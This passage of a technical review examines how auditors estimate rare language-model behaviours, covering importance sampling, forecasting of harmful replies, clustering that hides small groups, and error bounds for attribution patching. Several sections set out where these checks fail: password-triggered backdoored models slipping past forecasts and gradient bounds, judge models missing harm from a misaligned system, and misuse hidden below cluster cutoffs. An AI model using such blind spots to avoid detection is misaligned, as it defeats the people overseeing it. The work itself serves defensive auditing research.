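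Splitting's random moves also depend on an assumed formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu use one that allows more extreme values than a bell curve. When they tried alternatives on 12 hexadecimal targets in the two-layer model, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a bell curve, compared with one of 12 with their usual formula. The moves can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as Quadratic Logit Decomposition for each target.

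The true probabilities in this benchmark are themselves uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on every model, even with equal penalties. Splitting kept its lead when they gave more weight to the rarest of the remaining targets.

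### Rare replies to a single query

So far only the inputs have been random, because these models always output the token with the highest logit. Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a safety-trained model, on 313 harmful queries. When the model always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each query, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

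One study uses importance sampling to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour from fewer replies. It creates an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to the activations to make refusal less likely, samples replies from a blend of the copy and the original, and weights each reply by how likely the original was to write it. On five models, this matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

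Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one query, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, about once in 200 billion replies. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, the rate was 1.5 in 1,000. The first rate is too low to confirm with any practical test, but ordinary sampling could check the second, so an auditor who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

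### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, uses such per-query rates to forecast what happens when a model receives many more queries. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the behaviour. Even if this probability is low for every query, the risk adds up over many queries.

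The worst query in a large set is usually worse than the worst in a small one, and Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how much worse. They convert each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, so the forecast is about one in 460 for 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for 100,000.

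The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. Most tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from its token probabilities. Samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest such probability for any query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores.

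The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least three orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

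The forecasts depend on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't test them on queries from a different distribution. The straight line also relies on the worst queries in a large set continuing a trend seen among the worst in a small one. A model that misbehaves only when a query contains a secret password would break that assumption, because queries without the password may show no trend towards the misbehaviour.

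### Estimates from the weights

The methods above all run the model many times. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, want to calculate the probability from the network's weights instead. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without attention heads. The method describes the inputs by their averages, correlations and further terms that measure departures from a bell curve. It then works out how the weights change that description layer by layer, up to the output.

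The method was tested on networks 256 neurons wide, with an output above a fixed threshold as the rare event. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. Ordinary sampling with the same compute would almost always produce no events that rare. There is also a proof that, in wide enough networks of fixed depth, a version of the method matches the accuracy of sampling with a fraction of the compute, provided the required accuracy is high enough.

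That guarantee concerns average error over networks with random weights and does not extend to trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make the network depend on specific departures from the bell curve that the method would leave out. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of small trained models, says that even matching random sampling by working from the weights would be "a major research breakthrough" for one model with only 432 parameters.

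Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying them could be hopeless even in principle. ARC therefore plans to record the structure in a network as training creates it. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights would not have that record.

### Choosing the behaviour first

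All these methods need a test for the behaviour before they can start. Wu and Hilton's experiments tested for a single token, and they admit that developers could just filter out a dangerous token. The behaviours that worry safety researchers involve long replies or actions in the world. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model as the test, for example by asking GPT-4 whether some code contains bugs.

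Angell and colleagues use a model as the judge, but warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harm the judge doesn't recognise. The estimate would then omit that harm, however many samples it used. ARC's *Competing with sampling* raises the same problem for its own plan to train models against a catastrophe detector.

An auditor could do without the judge by choosing an internal event, such as the activation of a particular latent that never activated in the sample. The auditor can calculate exactly whether the latent activates on a given input, and importance sampling could in principle estimate how often it does. None of these studies tried this, and the auditor would still need a latent for the dangerous feature and some reason to choose it.

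## What does clustering do to small groups?

Clustering sorts a large sample into groups of similar items, so an auditor can inspect each group without knowing in advance which behaviour to look for. But the usual methods tend to merge small groups into larger ones, which can hide a rare behaviour even when the sample contains it.

### Where researchers use it

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used clustering to look for a language model's skills. They took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights, reasoning that predictions that rely on the same mechanism should have similar gradients. They then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters. In one cluster, the shared skill was continuing a numbered sequence.

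In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) clustered pieces of text by what happened inside the model, then searched for a circuit of sparse autoencoder latents for each cluster. This gave them thousands of circuits without anyone having to choose a behaviour.

Clustering also reduces how much people have to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that summarises users' conversations with Claude, groups the summaries and gives each group a title for staff to review. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) groups a model's sampled replies by their meaning and by the internal features behind them, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) groups texts by the latents they activate. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts sentences from models' written reasoning with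 a sparse autoencoder of only 5 to 50 latents. The autoencoder is deliberately small so that it captures the main kinds of variation and leaves out incidental detail, but it would probably leave out a rare kind of reasoning too.

### Why k-means absorbs small groups

The most common clustering method is k-means. The researcher picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the data points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance from points to their centres. Every point counts equally in that total, so a small group has little influence on it.

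Replacing one cluster with two lowers the average squared distance by

a × b × D²

where a and b are the shares of the points in the two new clusters and D is the distance between their centres. The product a × b is largest when the clusters are equal in size. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) discusses the resulting tendency towards clusters of similar size, known as the uniform effect.

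Suppose the data consist of a large bell-shaped cluster, with spread (standard deviation) s in every direction, and a small tight group at distance d that makes up a share e of the points. There is one centre to spare. Giving it to the small group saves e × (1 − e) × d², or about e·d² per point. Splitting the large cluster down the middle gives two halves with centres about 1.6s apart, which saves ½ × ½ × (1.6s)², or about 0.64·s². The small group therefore gets its own centre only if

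e·d² > 0.64·s²

At a distance of 10s, the group must make up more than 0.64% of the data. A group of one in 10,000 must lie about 80s away. Tamkin and colleagues represent each summary by 768 numbers. In 768 dimensions, a typical point in the large cluster is about 28s from the cluster's centre, so the small group would have to be almost three times as far out. *Clustering* (2018) describes the same behaviour, in which k-means may cut through a dense cloud of points while lumping in distant ones.

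Using more centres helps k-means find small groups. Once the large cluster has been cut into m equal pieces along different directions, splitting one of them again reduces the mean squared error by only 0.64·s²/m. When m passes about 64, giving a centre to the one-in-10,000 group at distance 10s reduces the error more. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives a small example with three unequal groups. K-means failed to recover them with k = 3, but with k = 6 it found both small groups and cut the large one into four. An auditor doesn't know how many groups there are, though, and so can't tell when k is large enough.

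*Distributional Clustering* (2019) shows that k-means centres are spread more heavily into the tails of a distribution than the data are. A set of k-means centres can therefore represent unusual points better than a random sample of the same size, but there is no guarantee that it will represent a particular group.

Some versions of k-means treat a cluster with very few points as dead and move its centre elsewhere. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compares a rule based only on the number of points with one that also considers distance. On KDD Cup 99, a dataset of network connections, with 4,096 clusters, the average error for the worst-represented 0.1% of points was 5.7 times as large under the count-only rule as under the other. Cluster sizes were about equally uneven under both rules, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. On census data, the two rules did almost equally well.

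Michaud and colleagues tested their own method on a network trained on 500 artificial subtasks. They set the frequencies so that the tenth most common subtask would occur about 1/25 as often as the most common, but the slope they recovered from the cluster sizes implies about 1/13. The cluster sizes were too even, as one would expect if the method split common subtasks and merged rare ones. They used spectral clustering, which starts from the similarity of every pair of items and applies k-means only at the end, so the thresholds calculated above don't apply exactly.

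### Small clusters and small minorities

A rare group that gets its own cluster may still be discarded. To protect privacy, Tamkin and colleagues normally drop clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example cutoff. In a run of 100,000 conversations, that cutoff would remove any behaviour rarer than one in 2,000, even if k-means had isolated it perfectly.

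Anthropic's safety staff run the system without these cutoffs, but the choice of k still sets a detection limit. Tamkin and colleagues withhold their values of k because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated misuse could occur without showing up as its own cluster.

The search for circuits has a similar limit. In most of their experiments, Marks and colleagues clustered 8,192 texts and chose the number of clusters, k, to maximise how many had more than one member. A behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 eligible texts has only about a 20% chance of appearing at least twice in a sample of that size. They also tried 100,000 texts, which would contain about ten examples of such a behaviour on average.

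The title of a large cluster can omit a rare group inside it, much as a neuron's label can omit the neuron's second role. In Tamkin and colleagues' system, Claude writes each title after reading 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it. A subject that makes up 1% of the cluster will be absent from its 50 summaries about 60% of the time. Even when the subject is present, the title may omit it, because the instructions ask for a title that reflects most of the summaries.

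Averages have the same weakness. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The comparison showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. But if five conversations in a cluster of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.02.

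The system led to enforcement, including bans on a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a kind of misuse that forms a large cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that the system cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, it assigned 94% to the right category, but missing every conversation in a category that made up 0.1% of them would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

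Merging can also hide components of a circuit. Marks and colleagues found several mechanisms in each of two clusters that had seemed to show only one. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" after "They were excited" and after "They asked us" by different routes. Their search could separate these routes because both had a large enough average effect. For another cluster, of number sequences, they kept only components with an average effect above 0.4. A component with an effect of 4 on 5% of the texts and none on the rest would average 0.2 and be left out.

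### Farthest-point selection

Another method gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of a group. Teofilo Gonzalez published it in 1985, and Wilson (2026), in *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers*, restates it with a short proof. The method starts with any point in the sample. It then repeatedly adds the point that is farthest from its nearest chosen point, until it has k of them. Call the largest remaining distance from any sampled point to its nearest chosen point r. If R is the smallest value that any choice of k points could achieve, then

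r ≤ 2R

The proof uses the k chosen points and the point that is still worst covered. These k + 1 points are all at least r apart, because the method would otherwise have chosen the worst-covered point earlier. Two of them must share the same nearest point in the best possible choice of k points. Both lie within R of that point, so they are at most 2R apart. They are also at least r apart, so r is at most 2R.

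The factor of two can occur. With points at 0, 1 and 2 and only one to choose, the best choice is 1, which puts every point within one unit. If the method starts at 0 instead, the point at 2 is two units away. *Fair Range k-center* (2022) notes that guaranteeing a factor below two is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method can do it for every dataset.

An auditor can measure r directly, so they don't need to know R. Any sampled item that lies farther than r from every other item must be one of the chosen items, even if it is the only one of its kind.

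However, the method also picks junk. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) warns that the next point chosen is very likely to be an outlier. In a text corpus, corrupted files and random strings could use up many of the choices. The paper's remedy is to allow for a share of outliers and to draw a few points at random from the farthest ones, instead of always taking the single farthest. If the allowed share is 0.1%, a dangerous group making up one in 10,000 points could be discarded along with the junk.

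The guarantee is also weak when r is large, which is common in high dimensions. In the 768-dimensional example, two ordinary points are typically about 39s apart, while a member of the small group at distance 10s is only about 29s from an ordinary point, so the method would tend to choose ordinary points first. When Wilson ran the method on a million 100-dimensional points derived from images of handwritten digits, increasing the number of chosen points from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced r by only 14%.

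So far the guarantee covers only the sample. Wilson proves that if every item in a larger dataset lies within δ of some item in the sample, the limit for the whole dataset is 2R + δ, where R is the best value for the whole dataset. An auditor can't measure δ for unseen inputs, but could draw new ones. If three million new independent inputs all lie within r of some chosen point, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in a million on the share of inputs from the same distribution that lie farther away.

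The effect of clustering on small groups depends on how the researcher measures distance. A harmless request and the same request with a secret password added may be almost identical as text, so a text-based measure would count one as covering the other even if the model treats them very differently. *FailureScope* (2026), for example, grouped 1,253 difficult tasks and found that which models failed on a task was a better guide to kinds of failure than the task's text. Even then, one cluster of 278 tasks did not separate cleanly from the rest.

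### Choosing data for a dictionary

Farthest-point selection might also help a sparse autoencoder learn rare features. Suppose a concept appears in one token in ten million. A training set of 500 million tokens contains about 50 examples. A random 1% of the set will probably contain one or none, but a subset chosen for variety could keep many more if their activations lie far from the others.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of subset in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of autoencoder on activations from three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with autoencoders trained on 500 million. They chose their "FPS" subsets by farthest-point sampling, citing Gonzalez's paper, but sampled separately from each batch of activations as it arrived. Gonzalez's guarantee therefore applies within each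 batch, not to the training data as a whole. The researchers also removed activations of extreme size.

Autoencoders trained on random subsets reconstructed activations better than those trained on farthest-point subsets. The farthest-point autoencoders got higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, meaning a language model's descriptions of their latents predicted activations more accurately. Farthest-point selection strongly favoured large activations. In the 5-million-token subset for Gemma-2-2B, activations were 29% larger than average. Large activations are not necessarily rare, and a rare feature that adds only a little to an activation would not make that activation stand out.

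None of the study's eight scores measures rare features separately, so the study doesn't show whether farthest-point selection finds more of them. Average scores are a poor substitute because they can be similar for autoencoders with very different latents. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was close to the 500-million-token result, but for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched latents in the version trained on more data. A direct test would take a fixed list of rare concepts and count how many have a latent under each method.

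## What do gradient shortcuts miss, and can the misses be bounded?

Sampling and clustering reduce the number of inputs a researcher has to examine, while attribution patching reduces the number of components to test. But attribution patching can rank an important component so low that no one tests it. Kramár and colleagues traced such misses to two causes, fixed both, and devised a test that bounds the size of the remaining misses. The bound applies to average effects, however, and a component that matters only on rare inputs can have a tiny average effect.

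### The estimate and its cost

Attribution patching estimates how much activation patching would change the score L, without rerunning the model for each component:

estimated effect of n = (value of n on the reference prompt − value of n on the clean prompt) × (gradient of L with respect to n on the clean prompt)

If a neuron's value is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the reference prompt, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. For a component made of many numbers, such as an attention head's output, the estimate is the sum of these products over all the numbers.

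One forward pass on each prompt gives the values of all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Across many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly with the component's value. Kramár and colleagues expect the relationship to be closer to linear for single neurons and heads than for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change.

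### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each token it can read from a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. It computes the weights from attention logits, one for each token. If one token's logit changes and the others stay fixed, its weight follows an S-shaped curve,

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the token's logit relative to the others. The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

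Suppose a patch moves z from 8 to −8. The attention weight falls by about 1.0, from 0.9997 to 0.0003, so the head stops reading from that token. But the slope at z = 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient estimate of the change is 16 × 0.000335, or about 0.005, which is nearly 200 times too small.

An attention head computes its logits by matching the current token's query against the key of each token it can read from, so queries and keys are the components most exposed to this error. Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, with Beijing and China as the reference. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights.

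Their repair recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the estimate would start from the true change of 1.0 instead of 0.005. For queries, the repair combines the queries from the reference prompt with the keys from the clean one. Doing the same for each key separately would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but their shortcut reduces this to the square. The whole repair takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

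For neurons, Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem of flat regions by patching the value after the neuron's own activation function, which makes its relation to the score closer to linear. This doesn't help with flat regions elsewhere in the model, and a component's effect may still pass through one several layers later.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

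The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking each of the other ten leaves the faulty 0.01. The sum is 1.10, which divided by 11 gives 0.10. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, since a 36-layer model would give about 0.04. Still, either estimate is large enough to move the component up the ranking.

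GradDrop improved the ranks of three badly ranked neurons in Pythia-12B. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its miss needs another explanation, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled each other.

### Results on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. The alternatives to gradient shortcuts were patching components in random order, patching random subsets, and patching fixed blocks of components and then searching the blocks with the largest effects.

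Attribution patching beat all of these, and the repairs improved it further. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped mainly on single prompt pairs, because cancellation depends heavily on the exact prompt and tends to average out over many. It also requires an extra backward pass per layer, so plain attribution patching is the recommended method for neurons over many prompts.

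The methods needed far less work to find 90% of the most important components than to find all of them, so the misses were a small minority. That is reassuring for a researcher studying how a model names countries, but an auditor looking for a hidden capability may need the last 10%.

Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so its success doesn't depend on closely matched prompts. The repaired method did notably worse when the researchers reversed the test on a name-completion task by copying clean values into the reference run, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the drop.

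### A limit on the remaining misses

To find out how large the remaining misses could be, Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components ranked highest by the repaired method and test all the others together. On each run, they draw a prompt pair, patch a random subset of these other components, including each with a small probability such as 1%, and record how much the score changes.

Each run gives information about every component, because the average change in runs that patched a component can be compared with the average change in runs that didn't. If effects simply add up, the other patched components contribute equally to both averages, so the difference estimates the component's own effect.

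Suppose there are 100,000 runs, so each component is patched in about 1,000, and the change in score has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference for one component is then about 1/√1,000, or 0.032. If the component's two averages are 2.03 and 2.00, the estimated effect is 0.03, but the true effect could be larger.

To rule out a large effect, the researcher therefore tries to reject the hypothesis that the component's effect is at least some threshold θ. In medical trials, the hypothesis to reject is usually that a drug has no effect. Rejection at 99% confidence requires θ to be at least about 2.33 standard errors above the estimate, so the smallest θ that the researcher can reject for this component is about 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10.

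The procedure repeats this for every component outside the top 1,024 and reports the smallest θ that it can reject for all of them. With a million components whose true effects are near zero, the largest estimate would be about five standard errors from zero by chance. The reported limit would then be about 0.16 + 0.07 = 0.23. Halving this limit would take four times as many runs.

This procedure doesn't need the stricter standard of evidence that testing a million hypotheses usually requires. If a component has an effect of at least θ, the procedure can go wrong only by rejecting that component's hypothesis, which has at most a 1% chance of happening. The results for the other components can only make the procedure more conservative.

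Kramár and colleagues compared these limits with true effects in Pythia-12B. In one case, the limit settled near the largest real miss fairly early. In another, with many prompt pairs and no large miss, it kept falling with more runs. With many prompt pairs, the test took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair.

### When effects don't add up

The calculation assumes that patching a set of components changes the score by roughly the sum of their separate effects. If pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by

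(probability of including each component) × (sum of the component's interactions with all the others)

Suppose a component has an effect of 0.5, and patching it together with any one of a million others lowers the combined effect by 0.00005. Each interaction is negligible, but they add up to −50. If each run patches each component with 1% probability, the error is −0.5, and the component appears to have no effect. More runs would reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate without correcting it. Lowering the probability reduces the error, but tightening the limit then takes more runs.

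A component can also matter without having an effect of its own. If either of two heads can do the same job alone, patching one changes nothing, but patching both removes the behaviour. The bound on single-component effects could be correct without either head counting as a miss. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that later components adjust to compensate for the patched one. Finding such groups of components means studying whole circuits.

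### Averages that look normal but aren't

The test, a version of Student's t-test, also assumes that the averages follow a bell curve. For a single prompt pair, the sum of many small effects should be close to a bell curve, and Kramár and colleagues found that this was roughly true in the data. They note that resampling the data would be more reliable than assuming a bell curve but would take more computation.

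The assumption fails when a component's effects are rare and large. Suppose a component has an effect of 20 on one prompt in 1,000 and none on the rest, for an average of 0.02. If the test patches it in 200 runs, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes a prompt where the effect occurs. The component then appears to have little effect, and if the other sources of variation are small, the test may report an upper limit below the true average of 0.02. Resampling the same 200 runs would not help, because none of them contains the effect.

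### Choosing the test before seeing the results

The researcher also has to choose the components and prompts before seeing the results. Suppose 1,000 components outside the top 1,024 have effects of exactly θ, and each has a 1% chance of passing the test by luck. It is extremely unlikely that all 1,000 will pass, so the test should detect the problem. But suppose the researcher then patches every component that failed, moves them to the list of known components and repeats the calculation on the rest with the same data. About ten of the 1,000 will remain, all of which passed by luck, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that no large misses are left. The researcher needs fresh runs to test the remaining components.

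Checking the limit repeatedly and stopping when it looks good causes a similar problem, because each check adds another chance of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with a range that stays valid however often the researcher checks. A simple version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6 × 0.05/(π²n²), so that the shares add up to 5%. This requires scores to stay between a known minimum and maximum, but it doesn't require a bell curve.

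Asiaee tested the method on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Restoring 13 attention heads to their clean values recovered about 97% of the behaviour on average. The simple version of the method needed 1,875 samples to establish that recovery was at least 90%, while a version that adapts to the observed variation needed 102.

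These tests showed that an effect was large, but an auditor checking for misses needs to show that many effects are small. With the basic formula for a fixed sample, estimating one component's average score to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 runs, so testing a million components separately would take about 18 billion. The adaptive version could reduce this considerably, but the method is still better suited to a shortlist than to the components left off it. Limiting scores to a fixed range can also hide effects. Asiaee sets recovery scores below 0 to 0, so a component whose restoration weakens the behaviour gets the same score as one that does nothing.

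The method also lets a researcher concentrate on suspicious cases and reweight the results, much as importance sampling does. It still estimates an average over the original distribution.

### Rare triggers

Suppose a component has an effect of 5 on one prompt in 10,000 and no effect otherwise. If the score is a log-probability, an effect of 5 changes the probability of the answer by a factor of about 150. But the component's average effect is only 0.0005, so it would rank below a component with an effect of 0.001 on every prompt, which is too small to notice on any of them.

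A correct limit of 0.01 on the average would allow this component, and even one 20 times as strong on the same prompts. Kramár and colleagues recognise the problem and saw a few cases of it, such as components that responded only to one particular name. They leave researchers to decide whether such components count as important.

Gradient shortcuts can also miss a component whose effects cancel across prompts. If it raises the score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often partly cancel in the name-completion task. Their ranking avoids this by averaging absolute values, but the subset test compares signed averages, so its limit does not cover components whose effects cancel.

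A researcher could rank components by their largest estimated effect on any prompt instead of their average effect. This takes almost no extra compute, because attribution patching already estimates each component's effect on each prompt pair. The ranking would expose the rare component if the sample included a trigger and the gradient approximation worked on that prompt. The subset test can also be run on a single prompt pair containing the trigger, so that other prompts don't dilute the effect, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such pair to test.

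### Adding the curvature

A gradient describes a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second term for how the line bends. If δ is the change in a component's value, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, then

true effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, g·δ. The second-order term measures curvature in the direction of the patch, through the whole network after the component. A second backward pass through the first computes this term without building the enormous matrix H. Computing both terms takes nearly three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

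Zhang and Wang argue that repairs to individual parts of the model are not enough, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function barely correlated with the curvature of the whole network, and correcting the estimates with the neuron's curvature produced errors above 750%.

The second-order term also gives a warning sign, called the reliability score:

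reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

Curvature barely changes the estimate when the score is near zero, but it could double or cancel the estimate when the score is near 1.

In the saturated attention example, the gradient predicted a change of 0.005. The second-order term adds 0.043, which raises the estimate to 0.048. This is still far below the true change of about 1.0, but the reliability score of 8 is a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the patch into several small steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimate for this example rises to 0.95.

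### Results across five model families

Zhang and Wang tested their correction on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
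|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps fixed this. Factual prompts remained difficult, and on Gemma-2-9B even five steps removed only about a fifteenth of the error.

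Such an error can make a search miss an important head. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested cutoff of 0.3.

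In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the cutoff flagged 40% of them, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far wrong. These figures imply that the cutoff missed about 64 badly wrong estimates.

Zhang and Wang also report smaller errors than those of Kramár and colleagues' repaired method, but they had to write their own version of that method. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original GradDrop blocks gradients one layer at a time. The comparison may therefore understate how well the original method works.

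### A guarantee about the sum

Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every effect with attribution patching, flagging components whose reliability score is at or above a cutoff τ, and correcting only those. They prove a limit on the total error of this procedure:

| sum of true effects − sum of estimates | ≤ τ × (sum of the sizes of the unflagged estimates) + ⅙ × (sum of Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖³ over all components)

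Here ‖δᵢ‖ is the size of the change in component i, and Lᵢ is a smoothness constant that limits how quickly the curvature can change during the patch.

An auditor needs a limit on each component's error, not just on the error of the sum, because errors can cancel. If one effect is underestimated by 5 and another is overestimated by 5, the error of the sum is zero, but there may still be a serious miss. The proof also shows that an unflagged estimate can be wrong by at most τ times its own size plus ⅙ Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖³. If the smoothness constants were known, an auditor could add this margin to every estimate and patch any component whose effect might be large.

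The constants have to be estimated. Zhang and Wang do this by measuring how much the curvature changes between the start, middle and end of each patch. This estimate can't exceed the true constant, but it may fall short because the curvature may change faster somewhere between those points. The resulting limits on the remainder held for 82% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so they are not guarantees, which would have to hold for every combination.

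The missing cases could include the ones that matter most to an auditor. Suppose a component controls a switch that follows the same S-shaped curve as an attention weight. The patch moves the switch's input from −20 to 20, which turns it fully on and has an effect of 1. The component also has an ordinary effect of 0.01 by another route. At −20, the slope and curvature of the switch are both about two billionths, so attribution patching estimates a total effect of only 0.01. The reliability score is about 0.0002, and the component isn't flagged.

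Measuring the curvature at three points doesn't help here. The curvature is almost zero at −20 and 20, and exactly zero at the midpoint, where the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, so the estimated smoothness constant is close to zero. With τ at 0.3, the calculated error bound for the estimate of 0.01 is about 0.003, but the actual error is 1. The example is deliberately awkward, but a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains a password might well contain a sharp switch.

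### A few exact measurements

Correcting the estimates for some components can also take longer than patching them all. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed several methods on neurons in Gemma-2-9B. For a name-completion prompt, correcting 256 neurons in one layer with the five-step method took 169 seconds. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds and left no approximation error. On factual prompts, patching them all took 53 seconds.

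Zhang and Wang suggest saving time by calculating the second-order terms for all components in one shared pass. But a shared pass mixes each component's own curvature with the effects of its interactions with other components. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, the combined size of these interactions was typically 77 times that of a head's own curvature.

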